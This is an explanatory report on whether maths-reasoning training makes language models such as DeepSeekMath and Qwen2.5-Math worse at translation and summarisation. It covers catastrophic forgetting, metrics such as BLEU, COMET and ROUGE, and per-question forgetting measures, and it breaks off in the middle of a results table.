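# Do language models get worse at translation and summarisation when trained to reason?

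## What is reasoning-focused training, and how could it make a model worse?

Reasoning-focused training is extra training that makes a language model better at solving problems in written steps, especially in mathematics. Developers usually apply it to a model that can already translate, summarise and answer questions. All of a model's abilities depend on the same set of numbers, which change with any further training, so training on algebra could in principle make the model worse at French. Studies disagree on whether this happens in practice, and how badly.

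A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The numbers that determine those probabilities are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a program feeds the model real text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made that probability higher. Written out, training lowers the loss

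$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $x_t$ for the token in position $t$. After trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, the result is a base model, which continues text but has had no lessons in following instructions. It can often translate or summarise all the same, because the web is full of translations and summaries to imitate.

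### Three ways of training for reasoning

Continued pretraining uses the most data of these methods. It keeps the loss described above and changes only the text, training the base model on hundreds of billions of tokens of mathematical web pages, textbooks, exam questions and code. All the weights can change over this long training run.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses far less data. Each example pairs a question with an answer, here a maths problem with a worked solution, and the model is trained to predict the solution token by token. People or other models write the solutions. Given a problem, a base model may well continue with another problem, while the fine-tuned model writes a chain of thought, meaning the intermediate steps that lead to an answer.

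Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model problems with no solution to copy. The model writes several answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less. A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. For one question the model writes $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and answer $i$ counts with the strength

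$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, with a right answer scoring 1 and a wrong one 0. The right answer then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes up the probability of every token in the right answer and pushes down the probability of every token in the wrong ones. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from the copy that entered the RL stage. That copy has usually been through the earlier maths stages, so the penalty can help preserve the abilities that remain after those stages but can't restore abilities lost during them.

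Shao and colleagues describe SFT and RL with one formula, in which the methods differ in where the answers come from and how much each one counts. SFT uses a fixed collection of answers and counts them all equally, while RL uses the model's own answers and weights them by score. SFT can therefore push a model towards wording it would never have produced, whereas RL mostly changes how often the model gives answers it already produces. Consistent with this, they found that after RL the most common answer among several attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve. RL may therefore do less harm to older abilities, though InstructGPT (below), an early and well-documented case of lost translation ability, is evidence against this.

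### How developers made the two central models

DeepSeekMath and Qwen2.5-Math, both from 2024, went through all three kinds of training. The table lists the continued-pretraining stages, including the code stage that came before DeepSeekMath.

| Starting model | Resulting model | New tokens | What went in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B (general) | DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5 | 2 trillion | 70% source code, 10% Markdown and StackExchange, 7% text about code, 7% text about maths, 6% general Chinese and English |
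| DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5 | DeepSeekMath-Base | 500 billion | 56% maths web pages, 20% GitHub code, 10% arXiv papers, 10% general English and Chinese web text, 4% mathematical code |
| Qwen2.5 (general) | Qwen2.5-Math | over 1 trillion | maths web pages, books, code, encyclopaedias, exam questions and machine-written problems; proportions unpublished |

The DeepSeek models make it hard to isolate what maths training does to language, because training on code came first. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder*, had already trained the general model on 2 trillion tokens, mostly code (their conclusion gives 2 billion, presumably a slip). The share of general text then rose from 6% to 10% in the maths stage. If the model lost some ability to translate, much of the loss may have happened before the maths stage, and a comparison that starts from the code model would miss it. Maths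 web pages made up 56% of the maths stage's 500 billion tokens, or 280 billion, but came from a corpus of 120 billion, so the model must have been trained on that corpus more than twice.

Qwen2.5-Math had a cleaner starting point, the general model Qwen2.5, though that model had also seen some maths. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that they trained an earlier model, Qwen2-Math, on 700 billion tokens of mathematical material and used its largest fine-tuned version to write more. They then added further web pages, books and code, especially in Chinese, and trained Qwen2.5 on the enlarged collection. They give no percentages, no split between English and Chinese, and no figure for ordinary text, so nobody outside the company can tell how much general language the model went on seeing. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024), the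 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5 already included training data from Qwen2.5-Math. Comparing the two models therefore shows the effect of adding much more maths to a model that had already seen some, and probably understates the effect of the maths.

The later stages were narrower still. For SFT, Shao and colleagues used 776,000 English and Chinese maths problems with solutions in words, in programs or in a mixture of both. For RL they used about 144,000 questions related to two collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), with 64 sampled answers per question. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on 2 million English and 500,000 Chinese chain-of-thought solutions, plus a further set in which the model calls a Python interpreter. For RL they kept 66,000 questions, those on which the model got between two and five of eight attempts right. Their reward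 was

$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1),$$

where $r_v$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $r_m$ is a score from a second model trained to rank solutions, and $\sigma$ squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1. A correct answer thus always beats a wrong one. The two teams list no translation or summarisation examples at either stage.

That matters when comparing the finished chat versions. The Qwen Team fine-tuned the general Qwen2.5 on over a million SFT examples, which covered long texts, instruction-following and, with the help of a translation model, the transfer of skills between languages. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct was fine-tuned on maths problems instead. If it translates worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct, the gap combines any damage from maths training with the effect of missing that general fine-tuning.

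### What counts as a simple language task

In this report, a simple language task is one that the earlier model already did well and that needs little step-by-step work, such as translating a news sentence from French or summarising a news article in three sentences. The earlier model must have done the task well, or it would have no skill to lose. A task that needs many steps might benefit from the reasoning practice, which would hide the damage. Some translation and summarising doesn't fit this definition, since translating a poem or summarising a report of several hundred pages may well take planning.

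Developers often describe tests that involve neither translation nor summarisation as language tests. Shao and colleagues, for example, measure "natural language understanding" with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. A higher MMLU score means that a model answers exam questions better, but it is weak evidence that the model translates French better.

### Catastrophic forgetting

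Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an old skill when a neural network learns a new one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trace it to the weights that matter for the old task, which training changes to suit the new one. Plain training on new data repeats the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta),$$

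where $\eta$ is a small step size and the gradient $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ points in the direction that raises the error on the new data fastest, so that stepping against it lowers the error. The error on the old data, $L_{\text{old}}$, appears nowhere in this line. It may rise, fall or stay put, and nothing in the procedure would react. The team demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. They made each new task by scrambling the pixels of every image in one fixed way, and a network that moved on to a second scrambling forgot the first, and forgot more of it the longer the new training went on. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a study also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the comparison and again found much more forgetting under plain training than with a penalty that protects important weights.

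Forgetting is still not a certainty. For a small step, the change in the old error is roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the old error falls along with the new one. If they point in opposite directions, the old error rises. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call the first outcome transfer and the second interference in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*. Most mathematical text consists of English or Chinese sentences with formulas in between, so it is not obvious whether to expect transfer or interference for translation or summarising.

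Both signs can occur in a single training run. Shao and colleagues trained a small model of 1.3 billion weights on 400 billion tokens of code and then on 150 billion tokens of maths alone. Its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, rose from 12.2% to 25.0% during the code stage and fell back to 12.2% during the maths stage. Over that same maths stage, its MMLU score rose from 25.0%, the level expected from guessing among four options, to 36.2%. When the team mixed the code in with the maths, the HumanEval score reached 29.3%. Mixing in old data makes $L_{\text{old}}$ part of the update, but this option is mostly open to the original developer. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) notes that outsiders who fine-tune a published model typically have no access to its pretraining data.

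A model can also get worse without losing anything from its weights. After long training on maths solutions, it may treat a request for a translation as a problem to solve in steps, or reply in English or Chinese because its recent training was in those languages. Either behaviour would lower its score. This is an inference from the training recipes, but it means a lower score alone does not prove forgetting in the strict sense used by Kirkpatrick and colleagues.

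### Two older cases

Reports of this kind of damage predate the current interest in reasoning. The two cases below are historical background and don't involve reasoning models.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its base model GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, then applied RL with a reward model trained to imitate the contractors' preferences. People much preferred the result, but performance fell on several standard tests, including French-to-English translation. The team called this loss an "alignment tax". The figures below are BLEU scores, which measure on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. The test had 1,500 sentence pairs, and the prompts contained an instruction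 but no examples.

| Model size (weights) | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RL | After RL with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 30.65 | 25.56 | 19.85 | 25.77 |
| 6 billion | 34.99 | 33.25 | 25.22 | 30.41 |
| 175 billion | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

The largest model lost almost 15 points, about 2 of them in SFT and the rest in RL. So RL can do damage too, depending largely on what it rewards. Over 96% of the training data was in English, which may have contributed. Putting fifteen sample translations in the prompt raised the RL model's score only to 26.58, so it probably did not just misunderstand the request. But the scoring may have exaggerated the damage, because Ouyang and colleagues cut off every output at the first line break. A model that had learned to open with a remark before translating would have lost points for that alone.

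The same experiment gives much less clear results for summarising. The results table has identical rows for news articles and Reddit posts, so at least one must be a copying error. The contractors' judgements are more useful. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the source, including summarising, they found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. The same training programme made translation worse but improved faithfulness to the source.

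In the other case, which is closer to mathematics, Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency*, took BERT, a small model that classifies text but does not write it, and trained it further on pure arithmetic. They then tested it on GLUE, a set of nine English comprehension tests. The score for telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones fell from 0.59 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 83.85% to 32.73%, about what guessing among three options would give. Accuracy at recognising whether a film review is favourable fell only from 91.62% to 88.07%. The score on a test of what a pronoun refers to did not change, but it had little room to fall, because BERT scored only 56.33% on this two-way choice before the arithmetic training.

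To explain the uneven damage, Sharma and colleagues identified the 800 weights that mattered most for arithmetic in each layer they examined, then checked how much several language tasks relied on those weights. Tasks that had suffered relied on them more than the pronoun test did. This fits the gradient argument and suggests that "language ability" is too broad a category, so the same training could affect translation and summarising quite differently. However, the losses probably would not be the same size in Qwen2.5-Math or DeepSeekMath, because BERT is far smaller and was further trained on bare arithmetic, whereas the two maths models were trained on web pages in which people explain their mathematics in prose.

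## How do researchers measure what a model has lost?

To measure a loss, researchers need two scores on the same test and some assurance that only the training differs between them. Many published comparisons lack that assurance. The scores also miss some faults, including a few that maths training might plausibly cause, such as answers in the wrong language or reasoning written out before the translation.

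### Which two scores to compare

The most direct comparison tests one model before and after the training. For example, researchers can give the same sentences to Qwen2.5-Math and to Qwen2.5, the general base model its developers built it from. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared the two models in nearly 30 such pairs, using the saved weights each trained model had started from. They tested the models mostly on exam-style questions and never on translation or summarisation.

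A before-and-after test can detect only losses from the training between the two versions tested. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its starting point, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If Qwen2.5 had already lost some language ability in becoming Qwen2.5-Math, this comparison could not detect it.

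Such a test also doesn't show which part of the training did the harm. Further training on a trillion tokens of any text might change a model's translation score, so to attribute the change to the maths, researchers need to compare the model with a copy that had the same amount of further training on ordinary text. Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on a different question, the effect of the training method. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 maths problems with each of two methods, so that the method was the main remaining difference.

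Researchers often compare a reasoning model with a non-reasoning relative, such as Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Instruct. The gap between them also includes the effect of general fine-tuning that the maths model did not receive. Suppose the common ancestor scores 70 on a translation test, general fine-tuning raises one copy to 76, and maths training lowers another to 69. The finished models differ by 7 points, but maths training lowered the score by only 1. The 7-point gap is still useful to someone choosing between the two models.

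Some newer models have a thinking mode that researchers can turn on and off to compare results. Huan and colleagues tested the chat version of Qwen3-14B once with a special prompt marker that brings out a chain of thought and once without it. This comparison measures whether writing a chain of thought helps on a given task, but not whether learning to write one damaged the model, because the weights are the same both times. If training had lowered the model's scores by 5 points in both modes, the gap between the modes would be unchanged.

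Huan and colleagues also trained two models whose names contain "think" and "no-think". These labels can be misleading because they refer to the mode of the larger model that wrote the training answers. The two trained models have different weights, so comparing them compares two training runs rather than two modes of one model.

### Scoring translations

BLEU, the score behind the InstructGPT figures above, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, sets out the formula, which in its usual form is

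$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, $p_2$ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to $p_4$. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a system can't raise its score by repeating a phrase that is likely to match. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where $r$ and $c$ are the lengths of the reference and the output. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

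Take the French sentence *Le ministre a démissionné hier soir*, with the reference "The minister resigned last night". The output "The minister resigned last month" is wrong about the date. It shares four of its five words with the reference, three of its four pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two four-word sequences, so its score is

$$\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/4} = 0.2^{1/4} \approx 0.67,$$

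or 67 out of 100. The output "The minister stepped down yesterday evening" is correct, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference and scores 0. In practice researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, so single sentences rarely matter this much. The bias remains, though. A model that learns to paraphrase more freely will lose BLEU points without translating any worse, and some of InstructGPT's 15-point drop may be of this kind. BLEU is better at exposing bad output. According to Stap, it is particularly effective at identifying poor translations, even though it agrees less well with human judges when the translations are good.

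The chrF score works on sequences of characters, which makes it fairer to languages whose words change their endings. If the reference has the German *Häusern* and the output has *Häuser*, BLEU counts a miss, while chrF gives credit for most of the word. Machine Translate, a reference site on the subject, names this recognition of different word forms as the benefit of matching characters. The formula combines $P$, the share of the output's character sequences that occur in the reference, with $R$, the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output:

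$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* documents the defaults as sequences of up to six characters and $\beta = 2$, which means that missing text lowers the score more than surplus text. If a model writes an introductory remark and then a perfect translation of the same length, $P$ is about 0.5 and $R$ is 1, so chrF is about 83, while BLEU falls to about 50. If the model instead leaves out half of the translation, chrF is about 56 and BLEU about 37. Researchers who report only chrF may therefore hardly notice that a model has started adding remarks before its translations. Synonyms remain a problem, since "resigned" and "stepped down" share few character sequences.

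COMET replaces counting with a trained model. A multilingual language model turns the source sentence $s$, the output $h$ and the reference $r$ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a small network on top converts these into a score:

$$\text{COMET}(s,h,r) = f_\theta\big(\text{enc}(s), \text{enc}(h), \text{enc}(r)\big).$$

COMET's developers trained it to reproduce the ratings that people had given to translations in past contests, by minimising the squared difference between its scores and those ratings. COMET can therefore credit "stepped down yesterday evening" where BLEU does not, and Stap reports that its scores consistently match human judgements better than BLEU's do.

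It can also give high scores to useless output. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, took one system's translations from English and swapped them for wrong ones of several kinds. For English into Russian, the widely used 2022 version of COMET gave these averages, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Output | COMET |
|---|---|
| Translation into Russian, as asked | 0.853 |
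| Translation into Ukrainian instead | 0.797 |
| Translation into Chinese instead | 0.536 |
| Fluent Russian sentence unrelated to the source | 0.463 |
| Nothing at all | 0.316 |

Maths training on English and Chinese text might well cause the failure in the third row, off-target output. If a model wrongly translated one sentence in ten into Chinese, its COMET average would fall only from 0.853 to 0.821, which looks like a slight decline in quality. Zouhar and colleagues advise running a language detector first and scoring every wrong-language output as 0, which would lower the average to 0.768. They also advise checking against BLEU or chrF, where a Chinese output scores almost nothing against a Russian reference. The version of COMET that works without a reference can't detect this fault, because its input doesn't specify which language the user wanted.

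COMET scores from different papers may not be comparable either. Zouhar and colleagues scored the same English-to-Chinese translations with an outdated release of the software and with a current one, and got 0.911 and 0.862. For English to German, the outdated release gave 0.796 and the current one 0.837. Comparing a score from before reasoning training in one paper with a score from after it in another could therefore show a false gain or loss of 0.04 or 0.05. Running COMET at reduced numerical precision can be worse. With 8-bit numbers, the English-to-German average rose from 0.822 to 0.852, while the share of system pairs that COMET ranked in the same order as people did fell from 88.5% to 38.5%.

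MetricX, Google's translation metric, is also trained on human ratings. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) presents the version that Google Translate entered in that year's evaluation contest at WMT, the main machine-translation conference. The 2023 and 2024 versions estimate how many errors a translation contains, weighted by severity, on a scale from 0 to 25. Higher scores are worse, the reverse of COMET, so a table that lists both is easy to misread.

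An automatic score can mislead when a system has been optimised for it. Some translation systems write many candidates and keep the one that an automatic score rates highest. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that their automatic rankings may favour such systems, and they leave the official ranking to human evaluation. The same caution should apply to a model trained by RL with COMET as the reward, because a rise in its COMET score partly reflects training to score well on COMET.

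A good average score can also hide the loss of particular skills. When Stap fine-tuned models of 7 to 65 billion weights on pairs of translated sentences, their general translation quality rose, but most of the special abilities he tested got worse, starting with as few as 18,000 training examples. He tested control over formality, adaptation to a specialised field from a few examples, translation of whole documents and non-literal translation of idioms. The models were trained on translation rather than maths, but an average over single news sentences could hide similar losses after maths training, because none of these skills has much weight in it.

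### Scoring summaries

ROUGE measures how much a summary overlaps with a human-written reference, much as BLEU does for translations. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For each, researchers can report recall (the share of the reference that the summary covers), precision (the share of the summary that occurs in the reference), or F1, which combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$.

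ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference summary, so it can score a false summary above an accurate one. Suppose the reference is "The council approved the bridge" and a model writes "The council rejected the bridge". Four of the five words match, in the same order, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.80, and ROUGE-2 is 0.50. "Councillors gave the crossing their backing" is accurate but shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.18. The problem is more serious for summarisation than for translation, because a summariser also chooses what to mention. Two careful people may pick different points from the same article, and each summary would then score poorly against the other.

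ROUGE scores also depend on length. A longer summary tends to cover more of the reference, which raises recall, but its precision tends to fall. If training changes how much a model writes, its ROUGE scores will change even if its summaries are no better or worse. With reasoning models, researchers also have to remove the chain of thought before scoring. If they left 600 words of reasoning in front of a 60-word summary, precision would be only about 9% even if the summary matched the reference exactly.

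BERTScore compares meanings where ROUGE compares spellings. A language model turns every token of the summary and of the reference into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token's context. The program then pairs each token with the most similar one on the other side:

$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(r_i, h_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|h|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(r_i, h_j),$$

where $r_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors for the tokens of the reference and the summary, $|r|$ and $|h|$ are the numbers of tokens, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The final score is again $2PR/(P+R)$. "Crossing" now gets credit for "bridge". But "rejected" gets credit for "approved" as well, because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, even when they mean the opposite. Names and figures cause the same trouble, since "£3 million" and "£8 million" look much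 alike. Uncorrected scores also bunch together near the top of the scale, so a difference of one or two hundredths is hard to interpret.

A faithfulness checker compares the summary with the article itself, which ROUGE and BERTScore don't use. One common design splits the summary into sentences and uses a classifier that predicts whether the article supports each one. The score is the share of supported sentences. Another design generates questions from the summary, answers them once from the summary and once from the article, and counts how often the answers agree. More recently, researchers have given the article and summary to a large language model and asked it to list unsupported statements. All three methods automate what OpenAI's contractors did by hand when they looked for invented information in InstructGPT's outputs.

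Faithfulness checkers would flag "rejected the bridge", though they make mistakes, particularly when the support for a statement is spread over several paragraphs. They don't detect when a summary leaves out the main point, and a model that copies the article's first sentence gets a perfect score. A model could therefore appear to improve when its summaries go from bold and informative to cautious. Researchers need to measure coverage as well as faithfulness, and they can use ROUGE recall for this despite its faults.

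### Counting answers that flip

An average hides losses in another way, by cancelling them against gains. Harmon and colleagues therefore follow each test question separately. Let $a_i^{\text{pre}}$ be 1 if the model answered question $i$ correctly before the training and 0 if it did not, and let $a_i^{\text{post}}$ be the same for afterwards. Over $N$ questions, forgetting and backward transfer are

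$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\big], \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\big].$$

$F$ is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and $BT$ is the share that went from wrong to right. Average accuracy falls by $F - BT$, so it can stay the same however much the model forgets, as long as the gains match the forgetting.

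Here is an example with 100 questions of four options each:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 80 to 70. Behind that loss of 10 points, 18 answers turned wrong and 8 turned right. (With so few questions the loss of 10 has a standard error of 5 points, so a real study would use many more.)

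Some of these flips come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. A guess is wrong with probability $(k-1)/k$ and right with probability $1/k$, so there is one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong answers. If accuracy is $\bar a$, the share of lucky answers is

$$x = \frac{1-\bar a}{k-1}.$$

Before training, the model in the example gave 20 wrong answers, which implies 20/3, or about 6.7, lucky ones. It really knew about 73.3 answers, not 80. For a flip from right to wrong to be mere chance, the first answer must have been lucky and the later one wrong. Multiplying the two shares gives

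$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}) = \frac{0.20}{3}\times 0.30 = 0.02.$$

The corresponding formula for backward transfer multiplies the share wrong before by the share lucky afterwards, $0.20 \times 0.30/3$, which is 0.02 again. The corrected measures subtract these amounts and stop at zero:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}}, 0) = 0.16, \qquad BT_{\text{true}} = \max(BT - BT_{\text{chance}}, 0) = 0.06.$$

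Corrected forgetting is thus 16 points, and corrected backward transfer is 6. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10 points, moderate from 10 to 20, and high above 20, so this model's forgetting would count as moderate.

A model can't forget what it never knew, which is why they also report ceilings. The most a model could forget is the share it really knew before training, and the most it could gain is the share it really knows afterwards:

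$$F_{\max} = \frac{k\,\bar a^{\text{pre}}-1}{k-1} = \frac{4(0.80)-1}{3} \approx 0.73, \qquad BT_{\max} = \frac{k\,\bar a^{\text{post}}-1}{k-1} = \frac{4(0.70)-1}{3} = 0.60,$$

with zero as the minimum for both. The 16 points of forgetting are therefore about 22% of what the model had known. The ceiling on gains is less informative here, because only 20 answers were wrong to begin with and no more than 20 could turn right.

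The correction can still show forgetting in a model that has not changed. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.6, which means that the program drew each token at random, favouring the more probable ones. An unchanged model run twice would therefore give some different answers, and the method would count them as flips. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions and guesses afresh each time on those it can't answer. Per 100 questions, it would guess 6.7 correctly on the first run, and three-quarters of those answers would turn wrong on the second, which makes 5 flips. The formula subtracts only $0.067 \times 0.20$, or 1.3 points, because it applies the overall error rate of 20% to the lucky guesses, when the error rate on guessed questions is 75%. This leaves 3.7 points of apparent forgetting.

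Harmon and colleagues guard against this noise by running every test with at least three random seeds and reporting the mean and the spread. In a further check, they counted only questions on which two runs before training agreed with each other and two runs after training did too. By the same arithmetic, the unchanged model would then show only about 1 point of forgetting. The overall pattern of their results held up, so sampling noise probably does not explain their larger effects, but it could explain a good part of the smaller ones. Running the untrained model twice and reporting its flips beside the others would show directly how much of the measured forgetting is noise.

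The program that extracts the answer can also cause flips. Harmon and colleagues found coding models that stored the right option in a variable and printed it, which a search for a line such as "Answer: B" would miss. When they used another language model to extract the answers, the most extreme results shrank, but the general trends stayed the same. Their corrected measure can also register a failure to bring out knowledge that the model still has.

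The method needs adapting for translations and summaries, which are not simply right or wrong. For translation, a researcher could use COMET to score each sentence before and after training, then count the sentences whose scores fall by more than the unchanged model's scores vary from run to run. This would show whether the model no longer translates some sentences properly even though its average score is steady. However, COMET is least reliable on single sentences, and its errors would carry over into the count.

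### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues wanted one number for how far gains in maths carry over to other tasks. They sort their tests into maths, other reasoning and non-reasoning. The non-reasoning group covers questions about a passage, following instructions, recognising invented content and common sense about time, and none of its tests asks for a translation or a written summary. For a group $g$ of $n$ tests, they average the relative change from the starting model's score $s_j$ on test $j$ to the trained model's score $t_j$:

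$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{t_j}{s_j}-1\right).$$

The index for non-reasoning tasks divides this by the gain in maths:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}\times 100.$$

Suppose training raises a model's maths score from 40 to 60, a relative gain of 50%, while its score on one language test falls from 80 to 76 and on another from 50 to 45. The language losses are 5% and 10%, which average 7.5%, so the index is $-7.5/50 \times 100 = -15$. If another training run caused the same language losses but raised the maths score only from 40 to 42, a gain of 5%, the index would be −150, ten times as bad.

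This happened in the controlled experiment. Huan and colleagues fine-tuned the two models in the lower rows on answers from a larger model, with that model's thinking mode on or off. The averages are plain means of test scores.

| | Maths average | Relative change in maths | Non-reasoning average | Relative change in non-reasoning | $\text{TI}_{\text{non}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.7 | | 45.7 | | |
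| SFT, thinking on | 49.8 | +157% | 21.1 | −65% | −41.2 |
| SFT, thinking off | 32.3 | +18% | 29.0 | −45% | −250.2 |

The model that kept more of its general ability has an index six times worse, because it also learned less maths. The index is a sensible measure of the trade-off, since it gives the loss in other abilities per unit of maths gained, but it does not measure how much a model has lost. It can even have the wrong sign. If a model became worse at both maths and language, the numerator and denominator would both be negative, so the index would be positive.

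Relative changes add another distortion because they give most weight to tests on which the starting model did badly. For the version that Huan and colleagues trained with RL, $\text{TI}_{\text{non}}$ is +29.3. It would be under 5 without CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, on which the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%. The starting model was given the passage, so it may well have scored badly because its answers were in the wrong format. If so, the rise reflects better-formed answers more than better reading.

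## Did Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeekMath get worse at ordinary language tasks?

Nobody appears to have published a test of either model on translation or summarisation before and after its maths training. The closest evidence is their scores on exam-style questions. DeepSeekMath scored higher than the code model it came from, but Qwen2.5-Math scored lower than the general model it came from, including on questions about language.

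### DeepSeekMath's results on general tests

Shao and colleagues tested DeepSeekMath-Base on the MMLU exam questions, on two sets of short programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP), and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), 23 tasks that mostly need several steps of reasoning. DeepSeekMath-Base scored 59.5% on BBH, against 55.2% for the finished code model.

| Model | MMLU | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
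| Code model, version from which maths training started | 42.9% | 40.2% | 52.6% |
| Code model, finished | 49.1% | 43.2% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeekMath-Base | 54.9% | 40.9% | 52.6% |

The code model appears twice because DeepSeek began the maths training from a version saved just before learning-rate decay. In this last phase of training, developers shrink the training steps, and scores usually rise. DeepSeekMath-Base went through its own decay phase, so it is fairer to compare it with the finished code model. In that comparison, maths training raised scores by 5.8 points on MMLU and 4.3 on BBH, but lowered them by 2.3 on HumanEval and 7.8 on MBPP.

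Shao and colleagues conclude that the model kept its coding ability, but this is true only in comparison with the unfinished version. Its coding was worse than the finished version's, even though a fifth of the data in the maths stage was code. General web text made up a tenth of the data, and translated sentences were presumably a tiny part of that. If a model keeps a skill by continuing to train on examples of it, translation had much less protection than coding.

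DeepSeekMath did improve on MMLU and BBH, but that doesn't show it kept its language skills. If the earlier code stage had already weakened the model's general ability, moving to web pages written mainly in sentences could have restored only part of it. Shao and colleagues omitted the general model that DeepSeek started with from this comparison, but included Mistral 7B, a general model of the same size from another company. Mistral 7B scored 62.4% on MMLU, 7.5 points above DeepSeekMath-Base. The two companies used different data, so the gap can't be attributed to maths training, but it does show that the code model was a weak baseline.

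The tests may also have favoured a maths model. MMLU includes algebra, statistics, physics and chemistry, and a model could raise its average through these subjects alone. Shao and colleagues also let the models write out their reasoning on MMLU and BBH, a skill that maths training strengthens. One of the 23 BBH tasks concerns translation, asking what kind of mistake a translated sentence contains, but they published only the average over all the tasks.

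There is even less evidence on the finished chat version. Yang and colleagues compared DeepSeekMath with their own model on MMLU-STEM, the part of MMLU that covers science, technology, engineering and maths. DeepSeekMath's base model scored 56.5% and the version after RL scored 64.8%. The later training stages therefore did no visible harm in these subjects, but they are the subjects closest to what the model was trained on.

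### When the maths text is in the wrong language

A smaller experiment by Shao and colleagues is more worrying for translation. They trained a separate copy of a general model with 1.3 billion weights on each of four collections of mathematical text, for 150 billion tokens each, and tested every copy on maths problems in English and Chinese. The table gives results for one English test, GSM8K, and two Chinese ones: CMATH, a set of school problems, and multiple-choice questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam.

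| Training text | Size (tokens) | GSM8K (English) | CMATH (Chinese) | Gaokao (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maths training | | 2.9% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
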